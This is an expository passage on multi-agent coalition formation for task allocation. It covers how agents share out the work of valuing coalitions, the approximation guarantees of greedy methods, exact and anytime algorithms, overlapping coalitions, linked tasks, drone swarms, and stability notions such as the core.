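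However, the comparison doesn't fairly represent Shehory and Kraus's method, because it set no size limit (k was equal to the number of agents) and they meant k to be small. In their method, only a coalition's members calculate its value, so with k = 3 the agents calculate each value at most three times. Twenty-five agents can form 2,625 coalitions of up to three members, which means at most 4,900 redundant calculations rather than 383 million. Rahwan and Jennings say that the ratio between the two methods stays broadly the same under a size limit, but the difference would probably not matter to a fleet that never sends out more than three vehicles together.

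Equal shares don't quite take equal time, because moving from one coalition to the one before it takes more steps in some parts of the list. Each agent therefore gets two separate blocks, one from each end of the list, with about 40% of its share in one and 60% in the other. These proportions were found by experiment. With 31 agents, the gap between the first to finish and the last fell from 291 milliseconds to 17. If some agents have faster processors, every agent times itself on a standard set of sums and sends the result to the others once. An agent that is twice as fast then takes twice as many coalitions.

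The scheme also helps between rounds, when some agents have left and the rest must recalculate. In the older method, each agent searches its stored list for the coalitions that can still form. With 30 agents, sharing out the work afresh among those still available took on average 40.7% as many operations as searching the list, even when the agents had stored nothing. Rahwan and Jennings had expected searching to take fewer operations.

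### Valuing only one's own coalitions

Under the 2007 rule, an agent may have to calculate the value of a coalition it doesn't belong to. In the transport example, A1 values A2 + A3 + A4, the only group of three that excludes it. This is harmless when one firm owns all the vehicles. If they belonged to rival hauliers, A1's owner would gain nothing from calculating that value correctly and might benefit from getting it wrong. Rahwan and Jennings assumed that agents calculate and report truthfully, and left selfish agents for later work.

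The negotiation scheme of Shehory and Kraus doesn't have this problem, because its agents value only coalitions they belong to. Having the lowest-numbered member value each coalition can achieve the same without messages. Payne and Riley discuss a 2012 method by Vinyals and colleagues that works this way. It avoids duplicates but divides the work very unfairly. With k = 3, A1 would value seven coalitions, A2 four, A3 two and A4 one.

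Payne and Riley wanted a scheme that needs no messages, has no duplicates, gives the agents equal numbers of coalitions and equal amounts of work, and assigns each agent only coalitions it belongs to. They judged that the Shehory and Kraus scheme meets only the last of these five conditions. The 2007 scheme meets the first three. It fails the fourth because the two-block fix makes the work more even but not exactly equal.

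Their solution places the agents in a circle and describes a coalition by its pattern of gaps, where each gap is the number of agents skipped between one member and the next. With six agents, {1, 2, 4} has the gaps 0, 1 and 2, because there are no agents between 1 and 2, one between 2 and 4, and two between 4 and 1. Every agent can apply the same pattern starting from itself, so agent 1 gets {1, 2, 4}, agent 2 gets {2, 3, 5} and agent 5 gets {5, 6, 2}. This pattern produces six different coalitions, one for each agent, and each agent belongs to its own.

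The agents need to go through each pattern only once. The gaps 1, 2, 0 are the same pattern as 0, 1, 2 from a different starting point, and would produce the same six coalitions again. In combinatorics, a *necklace* is a ring of coloured beads that counts as the same when it is rotated. Payne and Riley proved that the patterns correspond exactly to necklaces with two colours, one for agents in the coalition and one for agents left out. A known algorithm produces every such necklace once, in a fixed order and with a constant amount of work per necklace on average. If all the agents run it, they go through the same patterns in the same order.

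When a pattern of gaps repeats, several agents arrive at the same coalition. With the gaps 1, 1, 1, agents 1, 3 and 5 all arrive at {1, 3, 5}, and agents 2, 4 and 6 all arrive at {2, 4, 6}, so the six agents produce only two coalitions. The scheme assigns these to two neighbours in the circle, who always arrive at different coalitions, and assigns the next repeating pattern to the agents after them. Each agent can work out from its own number whether it is its turn.

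The two schemes divide the 14 coalitions of the transport example as follows:

| Agent | Rahwan and Jennings | Payne and Riley |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A4; A3 + A4; A1 + A3; A2 + A3 + A4 | A1; A1 + A2; A1 + A3; A1 + A2 + A3 |
| A2 | A3; A2 + A4; A1 + A2; A1 + A3 + A4 | A2; A2 + A3; A2 + A4; A2 + A3 + A4 |
| A3 | A2; A2 + A3; A1 + A2 + A4 | A3; A3 + A4; A1 + A3 + A4 |
| A4 | A1; A1 + A4; A1 + A2 + A3 | A4; A1 + A4; A1 + A2 + A4 |

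The shares are equally large in both columns. In the left column, the vehicle left out of each group of three calculates that group's value, whereas in the right column every vehicle belongs to every group whose value it calculates.

Payne and Riley proved two fairness guarantees, one for each of two slightly different versions of the scheme. If the turns for repeating patterns start afresh at each coalition size, the number of coalitions of any given size differs by at most one between agents. If the turns carry over from one size to the next, the agents' total numbers of coalitions differ by at most one. The first version suits cases where large coalitions take much longer to value than small ones. Its totals can differ by more than one, but with 24 agents the largest gap was only 14, when each agent had about 699,050 coalitions. With a prime number of agents, both guarantees hold in either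 version.

The new scheme is slower than the 2007 one. On a 2024 laptop with 25 agents and no limit on coalition size, one agent needed 67.5 milliseconds to generate its share, compared with 12.2 for the older scheme. Converting necklaces into gaps takes more than half of that time, because the program rereads all 25 beads every time, even if only a few have changed. Payne and Riley argue that the difference hardly matters in practice, since valuing the coalitions usually takes much longer than listing them. If each valuation takes a millionth of a second, one agent's valuations add about 1.34 seconds under either scheme, and the new scheme is only about 4% slower overall. Adding up a few capability vectors may take less than a millionth of a second, so the relative difference could be bigger for a fleet like the one in the example, though it would still be a matter of milliseconds.

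They also note that the 2007 scheme fails at 68 agents on a standard 64-bit computer because its counts become too large. This only affects coalitions of around 34 members, so the problem does not arise when coalitions are limited to a small size.

Payne and Riley designed their scheme for characteristic function games, where each coalition has a fixed value. In the 1995 method, coalition values change as coalitions take tasks. The scheme still works because the open tasks are the same for everyone within a single round, but the remaining agents must renumber themselves and divide the work again after each coalition leaves. Every agent must also know how many others there are, which is easy in a firm's own fleet but not in an open market where hauliers come and go.

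An agent has a reason to calculate the value of a coalition that includes it, but not always a reason to report that value honestly. For example, a haulier that would rather work in one group can understate the value of another group that includes its truck, and no other agent will have calculated that value to check it. The duplicate calculations in the original scheme could have exposed a false figure. Payne and Riley leave open how to design rules under which truthful reporting would be in each agent's interest.

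## How close to the best allocation does the greedy method come?

In the four-vehicle example, the greedy method reaches a total value of 9, the highest possible. A firm with fifty vehicles can't check its result by listing the alternatives, so it needs a guarantee that covers every case. The abstract of *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* claims "low ratio bounds". For disjoint coalitions, the claimed bound is that the total cost of the coalitions formed is at most a logarithmic factor more than that of the cheapest structure with at most k agents per coalition.

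Sandholm and colleagues, a group that included Shehory, later called this ratio bound "loose". The bound also leaves coalitions above the size limit out of the comparison. A firm that accepts the limit still has to ask whether low cost is its goal, and whether the bound holds when each vehicle can join only one coalition.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm comes from set covering, where groups may overlap. The mathematician Vašek Chvátal analysed a greedy rule for this problem in 1979. The rule repeatedly picks the group with the lowest cost per newly covered agent. The 1998 article cites his paper.

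The small set-covering example from earlier had four groups: {1, 2} at a cost of 5, {3, 4} at 3, {1, 2, 3} at 4 and {4} at 6. The rule starts with {1, 2, 3}, which costs 1.33 per agent. That leaves only agent 4, which {3, 4} covers for 3 and {4} for 6, so the rule picks {3, 4}. The total is 7, the lowest possible.

To see why the rule can never do very badly, split the cost of each chosen group equally among the agents it newly covers. Now take any group of three in the best cover, with cost c, and suppose the rule covers its members one at a time:

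1. When the rule covers the first member, all three are still uncovered. The group itself is available at c/3 per agent, and the rule picks the cheapest option, so this member's share is at most c/3.
2. When it covers the second, the group is still available and would cover two new agents, so the share is at most c/2.
3. When it covers the last, the group would cover one new agent, so the share is at most c.

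The three shares add up to at most c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 1.83c. If the rule covers two members at once, the total can only be lower. The same argument applies to every group in the best cover, and those groups together contain all the agents, so the greedy total is at most about 1.83 times the best total.

For groups of up to d agents, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, which grows about as fast as the natural logarithm of d. It is 2.28 for groups of up to five agents and 2.93 for groups of up to ten.

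### When groups can't overlap

The proof relies on the group of three staying available until the rule has covered all its members. In the disjoint version of the greedy method, the agents delete a coalition as soon as one of its members joins another. Steps 2 and 3 then fail, because the other two members can no longer fall back on that coalition and have to join whatever coalitions are left, however high the cost.

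With the same four groups, for example, the disjoint method chooses {1, 2, 3} and then can't use {3, 4}, because agent 3 is already assigned. Agent 4 has to work alone at a cost of 6, which brings the total cost to 10. The best selection without overlaps, {1, 2} with {3, 4}, has a total cost of 8.

A ratio of 10 to 8 is tolerable, but the disjoint method doesn't guarantee a ratio that low. If {4} cost 600 instead of 6, the disjoint method's selection would cost 604, while the best selection would still cost 8. The overlapping version would still find its cover for 7. If {4} weren't on the list, the disjoint method would leave agent 4 without a group, even though a selection exists that places every agent.

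The costs in this example are arbitrary numbers. Shehory and Kraus define a coalition's cost as the reciprocal of its value, which raises a separate difficulty.

### Low cost is not high value

In the four-vehicle example with k = 3, only two structures give every vehicle a job with a positive value:

| Structure | Values | Total value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A4 on t1, A2 + A3 on t2 | 8 and 1 | 9 | 1/8 + 1 = 1.125 |
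| A1 + A2 + A3 on t1, A4 on t2 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 |

The greedy method chooses a structure that costs 1.125, which is 2.5 times the lowest cost. This ratio exceeds the bound of 1.83 that holds for covers with groups of up to three. But the firm loses nothing, since this structure and the lowest-cost one are both worth 9.

Each coalition's cost is the reciprocal of its value. A coalition worth 0.1 adds 10 to the total cost, however well the others do, so the weakest coalition dominates the sum. Every extra coalition also raises the total, even when it earns money. In the example, the total cost rises from 0.125 after the first round to 1.125 after the second, although the firm has gained a delivery. Comparing costs therefore makes sense only between structures that place all the agents.

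Low cost does tell the firm something. If a structure has p coalitions with positive values, then

total value ≥ p² / total cost.

Two coalitions with a total cost of 0.45 must be worth at least 8.9 together. For a total cost of 1.125 the minimum is only 3.6, though the coalitions in the example are worth 9. A low total cost therefore guarantees a minimum value, but a structure with a higher total cost may be worth just as much as the lowest-cost one, or far more.

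Service and Adams showed how far the two measures can diverge, using three tasks with utilities q, 1 and q² − 1, where q can be as large as one likes. The instance works with just two vehicles. Suppose the task worth q needs a crane and a truck together, the task worth 1 needs only the truck, and the task worth q² − 1 needs only the crane. Suppose also that a coalition can't include members its task doesn't need. There are then two ways to give both vehicles work:

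| | Total utility | Total cost | Utility if q = 10 | Cost if q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane and truck together | q | 1/q | 10 | 0.1 |
| Crane and truck separately | q² | 1 + 1/(q² − 1) | 100 | about 1.01 |

An algorithm that keeps the vehicles together gets only 1/q of the best utility, while one that separates them has a cost more than q times the lowest. Since q can be any size, no algorithm can keep both ratios below a fixed limit. More computing time wouldn't help, because neither structure is good on both measures.

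The ban on unneeded members affects this result. If the truck could join the crane on the largest task without being needed, then with q = 10 the pair would have a utility of 99 and a cost of about 0.01. The utility would be nearly the best and the cost by far the lowest.

### Running the greedy rule on this instance

Since the claimed guarantee is on cost, one might expect the greedy method to keep the crane and the truck together. A calculation by hand, which is not part of Service and Adams's proof, gives the opposite result. With q = 10, the weights are:

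- crane alone: 1/99, or about 0.01
- crane and truck together: (1/10) / 2 = 0.05
- truck alone: 1

The crane has the lowest weight, so it leaves first. The truck then has only the task worth 1, at a cost of 1. The total cost is about 1.01, ten times the lowest possible cost of 0.1, although the total utility of 100 is the best available. With q = 1,000, the cost would be about a thousand times the lowest possible, even with only two vehicles and k = 2.

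If coalitions could overlap, the greedy rule would pair the truck with the already busy crane at an extra cost of 0.1. The total cost would be about 0.11, well within 1.5 times the minimum, which is the covering bound for groups of two.

Unlike the 1995 valuation, this instance uses task utilities and excludes surplus members, but a small change to the four-vehicle example has the same effect under the original formula. If the crane, A3, can lift 2.49 units instead of 2, A1 + A4 still have the lowest weight and take t1 for a value of 8. A2 + A3 can still do t2, but they now have so much idle capacity that their value is only 0.02 and their cost is 50, which brings the total cost to about 50.1. If A1 + A2 + A3 took t1 and A4 took t2, the values would be 4.02 and 4, and the total cost would be about 0.5. The total value is 8.02 either way.

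In this example, with four agents and k = 3, the greedy method's cost is a hundred times the lowest possible. The ratio grows without limit as the crane's lifting capability approaches 2.5, so no bound that depends only on coalition size or the number of agents can hold for all such cases. The logarithmic guarantee for disjoint coalitions therefore needs a further condition that excludes such cases.

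A limit on how much coalition values may differ would be one such condition. If no coalition were worth more than twice as much as another, any structure that placed all the agents would cost at most 2k times the lowest possible cost. This bound is weaker than a logarithmic one, and it gives no reason to prefer the greedy rule, since it holds for any method that places all the agents.

The greedy method's cost was far from the lowest in both calculations, but this may not matter much to the firm because the method also reached the highest total value. The firm still has no guarantee on the value the method will reach.

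### Choosing by utility instead

Service and Adams obtained a lower bound on total utility with a small change to the greedy method. In each round, the agents form the coalition with the highest task utility instead of the lowest weight. The total utility is then at least 1/(k + 1) of the best that coalitions of up to k members can achieve.

The proof compares the greedy choices with the best structure. Each greedy choice uses up one task and at most k agents. In the best structure, each of those agents belongs to at most one coalition, and at most one coalition has that task, so the choice rules out at most k + 1 of the structure's coalitions. All of these were still possible when the agents made the choice, so none has a higher utility than the coalition the agents formed. Their combined utility is therefore at most k + 1 times the utility of that coalition.

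This argument is based on counting the options that each choice rules out, since losing those options is what hurts the greedy method when coalitions are disjoint. It doesn't use overlaps or the fallback option that the covering proof needs.

The greedy result can come close to this limit. Suppose any two of a firm's four trucks can move a generator, for a utility of 10. One truck is refrigerated and could deliver flowers by itself, and another is a tanker and could deliver milk by itself, each for a utility of 9. With k = 2, the rule assigns the generator first, and all six pairs of trucks tie for it. If it picks the refrigerated truck and the tanker, the other two trucks have nothing left to do, and the total is 10. Sending the two ordinary trucks instead would bring the total to 28. The best total is therefore 2.8 times the greedy one, and the guarantee allows a ratio of up to 3.

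A tie-break that saved the specialised trucks for later would avoid this mistake. It wouldn't improve the general guarantee, because slightly different utilities could make the bad choice rank strictly first. For example, if the refrigerated truck and the tanker could do a separate job worth 10.1, the rule would send them to it.

Some later papers credit the factor of k + 1 to Shehory and Kraus, but it belongs to Service and Adams's utility rule. The original rule can do much worse. With k = 2, if a truck can do a task worth 100 alone or a task worth 51 with a second truck, the pair's weight is 1/102, lower than the single truck's 1/100, so the original rule sends the pair. The firm loses about half the utility, which is within a factor of 3, but such losses can build up in a chain. If the second truck is also the only one that can help a third with an even larger task, the firm has to compare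 weights again, and the rule's preference for larger coalitions can again outweigh the difference in utility.

The original rule chooses the coalition with the lowest weight, which is the one with the highest product of value and number of members. A smaller coalition that loses out can therefore be worth at most k times as much as the one that forms, where k is the maximum coalition size. Repeating Service and Adams's count with this allowance shows that the best allocation is worth at most k(k + 1) times the one the original rule finds, or 6 times for k = 2.

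The truck example shows that the original rule can fall short of the best allocation by a factor of more than k + 1. If the values of the flowers and the milk rise to 19 each, and surplus members are again excluded, the generator's product of 10 × 2 = 20 is higher than their 19. The original rule may therefore send the refrigerated truck and the tanker to the generator and finish with a total of 10. The utility rule starts with the flowers and the milk and finishes with a total of 48.

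In practice, the utility rule does much better than its guarantee, which for k = 3 is a quarter of the best utility. In Service and Adams's tests on random problems, its results averaged above 90% of the best utility and never fell below 50%.

### Could a fast method do much better?

In the worst case, the greedy method probably does not come close to the best allocation. Service and Adams proved that, without a limit on coalition size, finding an allocation within a factor of m^(1−ε) of the best is NP-hard for m tasks and any ε above zero, whether or not agents can pool their capabilities. Doing only the single most valuable task already comes within a factor of m.

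The difficulty is clear in a graph where each dot is a task worth 1 and each line is an agent with a unique ability that both tasks it joins need. Two joined tasks can't both get their shared agent, so doing as many tasks as possible means finding the largest set of dots with no two joined. Complexity theorists had already shown that this problem is NP-hard to approximate within the same factor.

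With a size limit of k agents per coalition, the corresponding barrier is of order k/log k. It comes from the problem of packing as many non-overlapping sets as possible when each set has at most k elements. If the elements are agents and each set is a task that needs exactly those agents, a good allocation is a good packing. For large k, the factor of k + 1 is therefore at most roughly log k times the best factor that any fast method can guarantee.

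### What an exact answer takes

A firm that wants the true optimum has to search through coalition structures, the possible ways of dividing the agents into groups. Sandholm and colleagues found the smallest number of structures it must search to guarantee anything about how close the result is to the optimum, when coalition values can be any non-negative numbers. For n agents, that number is 2^(n−1), made up of the structure with all the agents together and every way of splitting them into two groups. Four agents can be kept together in one way and split into two groups in seven, so the firm must search eight structures.

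Together, these structures contain every possible coalition, so one of them includes the most valuable coalition, worth v, and has a total value of at least v. The best possible structure has at most n coalitions, each worth no more than v, so its total is at most n × v. The best structure the search finds is therefore within a factor of n of the best possible, and no other search of the same length or shorter guarantees any bound.

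For twenty agents, this means searching 524,288 structures, only 0.000001% of the total. But the search guarantees only a twentieth of the best value, and sometimes it finds no more than that. If each agent is worth 1 alone and every larger group is worth nothing, the best total is 20 and the search finds 1. Also checking the structure in which every agent is alone guarantees a value within a factor of n/2 of the best, rather than n, but further searching improves the guarantee slowly.

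This minimum doesn't apply to task allocation with a size limit, where the utility rule needs far less searching. With twenty agents and k = 3, the rule requires checking only 1,350 coalitions for each task, and it guarantees at least a quarter of the best utility possible within the size limit.

Dynamic programming finds the optimum by working up from small groups. For each group, it compares the value of keeping the group whole with the value of the best way to split it in two, using stored answers for the parts. Sandholm and colleagues put the work at order 3^n, which is about 3.5 billion steps for twenty agents, while the number of coalition structures they can form is 52 trillion. The method gives no answer until it finishes. Rahwan and colleagues combined it with an anytime search, and for 25 agents the hybrid took 0.3% of the time dynamic programming took alone.

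### Choosing coalitions and tasks together

These exact methods form coalitions without taking the tasks into account. Präntare, Ragnemalm and Heintz point out in *An Algorithm for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Task Assignment* that forming the best coalitions first and assigning tasks afterwards can give a result arbitrarily worse than the best. For example, a hospital might assemble its strongest surgical teams when most of its patients have infections. The greedy method avoids this mistake because it values each coalition by a task that is still open.

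Präntare and Heintz solve the joint problem exactly in *An anytime algorithm for optimal simultaneous coalition structure generation and assignment* (2020). They assign each of n agents to one of m tasks, and a task may receive no agents. There are m^n possible assignments, or 16 for four vehicles and two tasks. Their algorithm first groups the assignments by how many agents each task gets. It then calculates an upper limit on the total value in each group by adding the highest value that any coalition of the right size has on each task.

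Take the four vehicles again, with task utilities of 8 for t1 and 4 for t2, and count a coalition that can't do its task as worth nothing:

| Vehicles on t1 | Vehicles on t2 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

The algorithm also calculates averages, which favour starting with three vehicles on t1 and one on t2. Only four assignments have that pattern, and the one with A4 on t2 is worth 12. No other pattern can exceed 12, so the algorithm stops without checking the other twelve assignments. If the firm interrupts a longer search, the upper limits of the unsearched patterns show how much better the best assignment could be.

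Präntare and Heintz tested their algorithm against CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimisation software, on random problems with eight tasks. With 16 agents and uniformly distributed values, their algorithm took about 1% of the time CPLEX needed. With more than 18 agents, CPLEX always ran out of memory, while their algorithm still found the optimum. On problems with 13 agents and 14 tasks, which have about 800 trillion possible assignments, it took about two seconds to find a solution more than 99% of the way from the worst to the best.

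They also tried it in the strategy game *Europa Universalis 4*, where computer players assign armies to regions. With up to eight armies, it found the best assignment every time in less than a twentieth of a second. The developers' random search rarely found it.

The algorithm needs a value for every coalition on every task, which limits the size of problem it can handle. With eight tasks, that means 8.4 million values for twenty agents and 8.6 billion for thirty. Präntare and Heintz (2021) later added dynamic programming to the search in *Hybrid Dynamic Programming for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment*, and the resulting algorithm again greatly outperformed CPLEX.

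*Anytime Heuristic and Monte Carlo Methods for Large-Scale Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation*, by Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz, presents methods for much larger fleets that do not guarantee an optimum. With a thousand agents and uniformly distributed values, the best method reached 99.5% of the expected optimum within seconds, while the leading exact solvers of 2021 found no feasible solution. Random values are a fairly easy test, because a thousand agents can form such a large number of coalitions that many have values close to the maximum. Allocation could be much harder for a fleet with one crane and forty jobs that need it.

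A firm can use the upper limits even if it never runs an exact search, by comparing the value of the utility rule's allocation with the highest upper limit over all the patterns. In the four-vehicle example, the rule can reach 12 by sending A1 + A4 to t1 and A2 + A3 to t2. The highest upper limit is also 12, so the firm knows that this allocation is the best possible, although the general guarantee for k = 3 is only a quarter.

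## What changes when an agent can serve several tasks, or tasks must follow an order?

Even the best allocation can leave capacity unused if each vehicle may join only one coalition. Suppose A4, the small truck with a hoist, is unavailable. The firm has two orders: t1, which needs six units of volume and one of lifting, and a crate, which needs one unit of each. All three remaining vehicles must take part in t1, because any two of them have too little volume or too little lifting capacity. Together they have one unit of volume and one of lifting to spare, which is enough for the crate. But all three already belong to the coalition for t1, so they cannot also carry the crate.

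If the vehicles can split their capability vectors, they can do both jobs:

| | Has | Gives to t1 | Gives to the crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A2 | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A3 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Total | (7, 2) | (6, 1) | (1, 1) |

At the earlier prices, the total value rises from 5 to 11, because the crate adds 3 and the deduction of 3 for idle capacity no longer applies.

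A2 and A3 now belong to two coalitions, which therefore overlap. Shehory and Kraus gave algorithms for this case in 1996. Each coalition still takes one task, but an agent divides its capabilities among the coalitions it joins, like a budget.

Not every ability can be divided this way. A2 can carry both loads on one trip if the destinations are close together, but the crane can't lift in two towns at once. It would have to do one job after the other, so the firm would need a timetable as well as an allocation. Splitting a vector works best for resources such as space, fuel, money or working hours.

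The 1996 abstract again claims a low ratio bound. Allowing coalitions to overlap removes the obstacle that disjoint coalitions posed to the set-covering proof. But that proof lets an agent join any number of groups, and once truck A1 has given all its volume to t1, it has none left for later coalitions. The proof therefore applies only where the agents still have enough capability left.

Overlap can also make the best allocation harder to find. When agents work alone or in separate pairs, standard matching algorithms find the best pairs quickly. *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games* (Zick, Chalkiadakis and Elkind, 2012) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete when agents can split their resources, even if no coalition has more than two members and no agent has more than three units. In the proof, some agents can earn 5 alone, or 6 by giving one unit to each of three particular partners.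 Many of these agents need the same partners, and finding how many can get all three is a known hard problem.

### Tasks that unlock other tasks

The 1996 and 1998 papers also cover tasks with a *precedence order*, where some tasks can't start until others are finished. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road to a hospital that has ordered a generator. Clearing the tree needs the crane and is worth 1. Delivering the generator needs a truck and is worth 20, but the truck can't get through until the tree is cleared. The crane could instead spend the day working at a building site, which is worth 6.

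If the agents value each task separately, they send the crane to the building site, which is worth 6, rather than to clear the tree, which is worth 1. The truck then can't deliver the generator, so the total is 6. Clearing the tree and delivering the generator would have brought in 21. The value of 1 may be fair for clearing a tree, but it leaves out the delivery that depends on it. The agents need to compare the value of the building site with the combined value of the generator delivery and everything that must come before it.

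Packages can share a task. If the same tree blocks a second delivery worth 15, both packages include clearing it, but the crane only has to clear it once. After the agents commit to the first package, the second needs only its own truck, so the agents have to recalculate the values of the remaining packages.

The counting argument behind Service and Adams's utility rule extends to packages, but with a weaker guarantee. Suppose the tasks form separate chains of at most L tasks, and each agent serves only one task. If the agents always choose the package with the highest total utility and then close its chain, each choice uses up one chain and at most Lk agents. It therefore rules out at most Lk + 1 packages from the best allocation, so the total utility is at least 1/(Lk + 1) of the best possible. With k = 3, chains of two tasks lower the guarantee from a quarter to a seventh. The search also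 grows, since twenty agents have 1,350 possible coalitions for a single task but up to 1.8 million ways to choose one for each of two linked tasks.

In both the example and this calculation, a predecessor is either finished or unfinished. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Cooperation with Task Precedence Relationships* (Gosrich, Mayya and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a graph of tasks, with reward functions attached to the tasks and to the links between them. In a later version, *Online Multi-Robot Coordination and Cooperation with Task Precedence Relationships* (Gosrich, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends on the coalition's size and on how well the robots performed the preceding tasks. For instance, a half-cleared road might be good enough for a van but not for a generator.

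In 2021, Shehory returned to linked tasks with Ahmadoun, Bonzon and other colleagues in *Decentralized Coalition Structure Formation for Interdependent Tasks Allocation*. They remark that coalition methods had seldom dealt with such tasks. Their agents pass around a token, and each holder adds information about its own abilities. In the first round, the agents look for any coalition structure that meets every requirement, including requirements on combinations of tasks, such as their order. In later rounds, an agent may change tasks or swap places with another if this raises the total score and breaks no requirement. With up to 100 agents and 20 tasks, the scores came close to the optimum. In this model, the tasks are parts of one larger job and the agents must complete all of them, so they don't have to decide whether a task is worth doing.

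### Agents and tasks that come and go

The last case in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* is an open system, in which agents and tasks can appear or disappear while the work goes on. Shehory, Sycara and Jha (1997), in *Multi-agent Coordination through Coalition Formation*, had already put coalition algorithms into a working system of agents that gathered and filtered information from the web, relaxing some of the restrictive assumptions to do so. Gerber and Klusch later proposed a scheme for agents with imperfect information about the tasks and each other, in which an agent tries to form coalitions only with agents it knows.

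Tasks that arrive late undermine the greedy method's guarantees, which are based on comparing each choice with the other tasks open at the time. If the only crane leaves for a job worth 4 and a job worth 50 comes in an hour later, the firm has to break a commitment or lose the better job. Overlapping coalitions help a little, because a partly committed vehicle can still use its remaining capacity for a new task.

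A recent system for small drones combines overlapping coalitions with tasks that appear during the mission. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-centric overlapping coalition formation for micro air vehicle swarm*, consider drones with different amounts of each capability, which search an area without knowing where the tasks are. Messages travel only a limited distance, and the network changes as the drones move. Their method works as follows:

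1. A drone that detects a task becomes its auctioneer and broadcasts the task's position and capability vector. Other drones relay the message up to a fixed number of times, the hop limit.
2. Drones that receive it reply with the capabilities they have left and an estimated arrival time.
3. The auctioneer adds one bidder at a time, starting with the highest score, until the coalition has enough of every capability. The score is the expected benefit minus the travel cost and a penalty for slow communication.
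4. The members arrive together, do the task and keep whatever capabilities they haven't used for later coalitions.

If the bids fall short, the auctioneer tries again a limited number of times before releasing the drones.

The members divide the work so that they end up with similar amounts left. If three drones have 9, 7 and 3 units and the task needs 10, they spend 6, 4 and 0, and each has 3 left. Emptying the first drone and taking one unit from the second would leave 0, 6 and 3, and the first drone could no longer contribute that capability. But the published formula doesn't always work. If the drones have 10, 3 and 0 units and the task needs 4, it gives the second drone a share of −1.5. Leaving that drone out and applying the formula again would fix this.

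Liao and colleagues compared their method with a greedy method for disjoint coalitions and with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate allocations over many generations. They simulated eight tasks in a five-kilometre square, with 200 runs for each swarm size. With 10 drones, their method finished the mission in 298.6 seconds on average, with a utility of 220.2. With 30 drones, it took 238.2 seconds, with a utility of 248.6. It was considerably faster than both alternatives at every swarm size, but Liao and colleagues describe its advantage in utility as marginal.

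This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from overlap, because neither alternative was designed for a changing network. Running the same auction with each drone limited to one coalition would have isolated the effect of overlap. In the worked example with six drones, the two coalitions don't even share a member.

The best hop limit depended on communication delay. In the setting with shorter sensor and radio ranges, utility kept rising up to five hops, the highest limit tested, when the delay was 0.02 seconds. With a delay of one second, utility peaked at two hops and then fell sharply, because the drones had moved apart before the auction ended. All these results come from simulations, and Liao and colleagues plan flight tests. They also plan to add priorities, because the drones currently serve tasks in the order they find them.

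### When the agents have their own interests

The drones have one owner, so it doesn't matter if one gives more than the others, but it may matter to other agents. Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, gives the example of taxi drivers with different cabs, who can carry more by working together but each want to earn more for themselves. If a driver can belong to several coalitions, leaving one may also affect the driver's income from the others.

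Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, built a theory around this question. The main definitions are:

- A *partial coalition* is a list of shares (r_1, …, r_n), where r_j is the fraction of agent j's resources that goes into it. A function v gives the value of each such list.
- A *coalition structure* is here a list of partial coalitions in which no agent's shares add up to more than 1.
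- Only the agents that contribute to a partial coalition may divide its value.

Most of their examples are *threshold task games*, which have a single resource. A partial coalition earns a task's utility if its members' contributions total at least the task's threshold, and any number of coalitions can take the same type of task.

Three agents have 2 units each, and each task needs 3 units and pays 1. Without overlap, they can complete only one task. No division of the payment is then stable, as with the three letter carriers, because some pair always gets less than the 1 it could earn by itself. With overlap, one agent gives a unit to each of the others, they complete two tasks, and each agent can receive 2/3. This arrangement is stable because any two agents get 4/3 together and could earn only 1 by leaving.

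Allowing coalitions to overlap can also destroy stability. Suppose three agents have 9, 1 and 1 units of resources, and one type of task needs 8 units and is worth 100, while another needs 2 units and is worth 1. Without overlap, the large agent does the first task and the two small agents do the second together. With overlap, the large agent has a spare unit and can offer either small agent a better deal on the second task. The small agent left out can then make a counter-offer, so no arrangement is stable.

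The *core* is the set of outcomes that no group of agents can leave in a way that benefits every member. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions, which differ in what the leavers keep from coalitions they still share with others:

| Version | What the leavers keep |
|---|---|
| Conservative core | Nothing |
| Refined core | Their pay from any coalition to which none of them has changed its contribution |
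| Optimistic core | Also whatever a reduced coalition can still earn, after the remaining members get their original pay |

Suppose company 1 has 4 units of resource and company 2 has 6. A project with 5 units pays 15, and one with 4 units pays 10. The companies run two projects with 5 units each. Company 2 puts 4 units into the first project and 2 into the second, and gets 8 and 7 from them, or 15 in total. Under the conservative rule, it has no reason to leave, because its 6 units would also earn 15 if it left both projects and worked alone. Under the refined rule, it can leave just the first project, earn 10 with the 4 units this frees, and keep its 7 from the second, for a total of 17. The arrangement is therefore in the conservative core but not in the refined core.

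If each company instead puts half its resources into each project, leaving one project frees only 3 of company 2's units, too few to earn anything. If company 2 gets 12 from the first project and 3 from the second, the arrangement is stable under the refined rule but not under the optimistic one. Company 2 can cut its contribution to the first project from 3 units to 2, and the project still earns 10. Company 1 takes its original 3 and company 2 keeps 7. Company 2 also leaves the second project and uses its 4 free units to earn another 10, again making 17 in total. If its pay were 8 and 7 instead, the same move would bring it only 13, and the arrangement would be stable under all three rules.

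The more leavers can keep, the fewer outcomes are stable. The optimistic core therefore lies inside the refined core, which lies inside the conservative core. In threshold task games, every outcome in any of the three has the highest possible total value, so any stable arrangement that selfish agents reach is also one that a common owner would want. Which version applies depends on the contracts. If hauliers refuse all further business with anyone who breaks an agreement, they follow the conservative rule, whereas separate contracts for each job are closer to the refined rule.

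The choice of rule also affects how hard it is to check whether an arrangement is stable. The conservative core can be tested quickly if the weights, thresholds and utilities are small whole numbers. Agents that leave give up everything they share with others, so only their combined resources matter. For each possible total, the test compares the most a group with that total could earn alone with the least any such group receives now.

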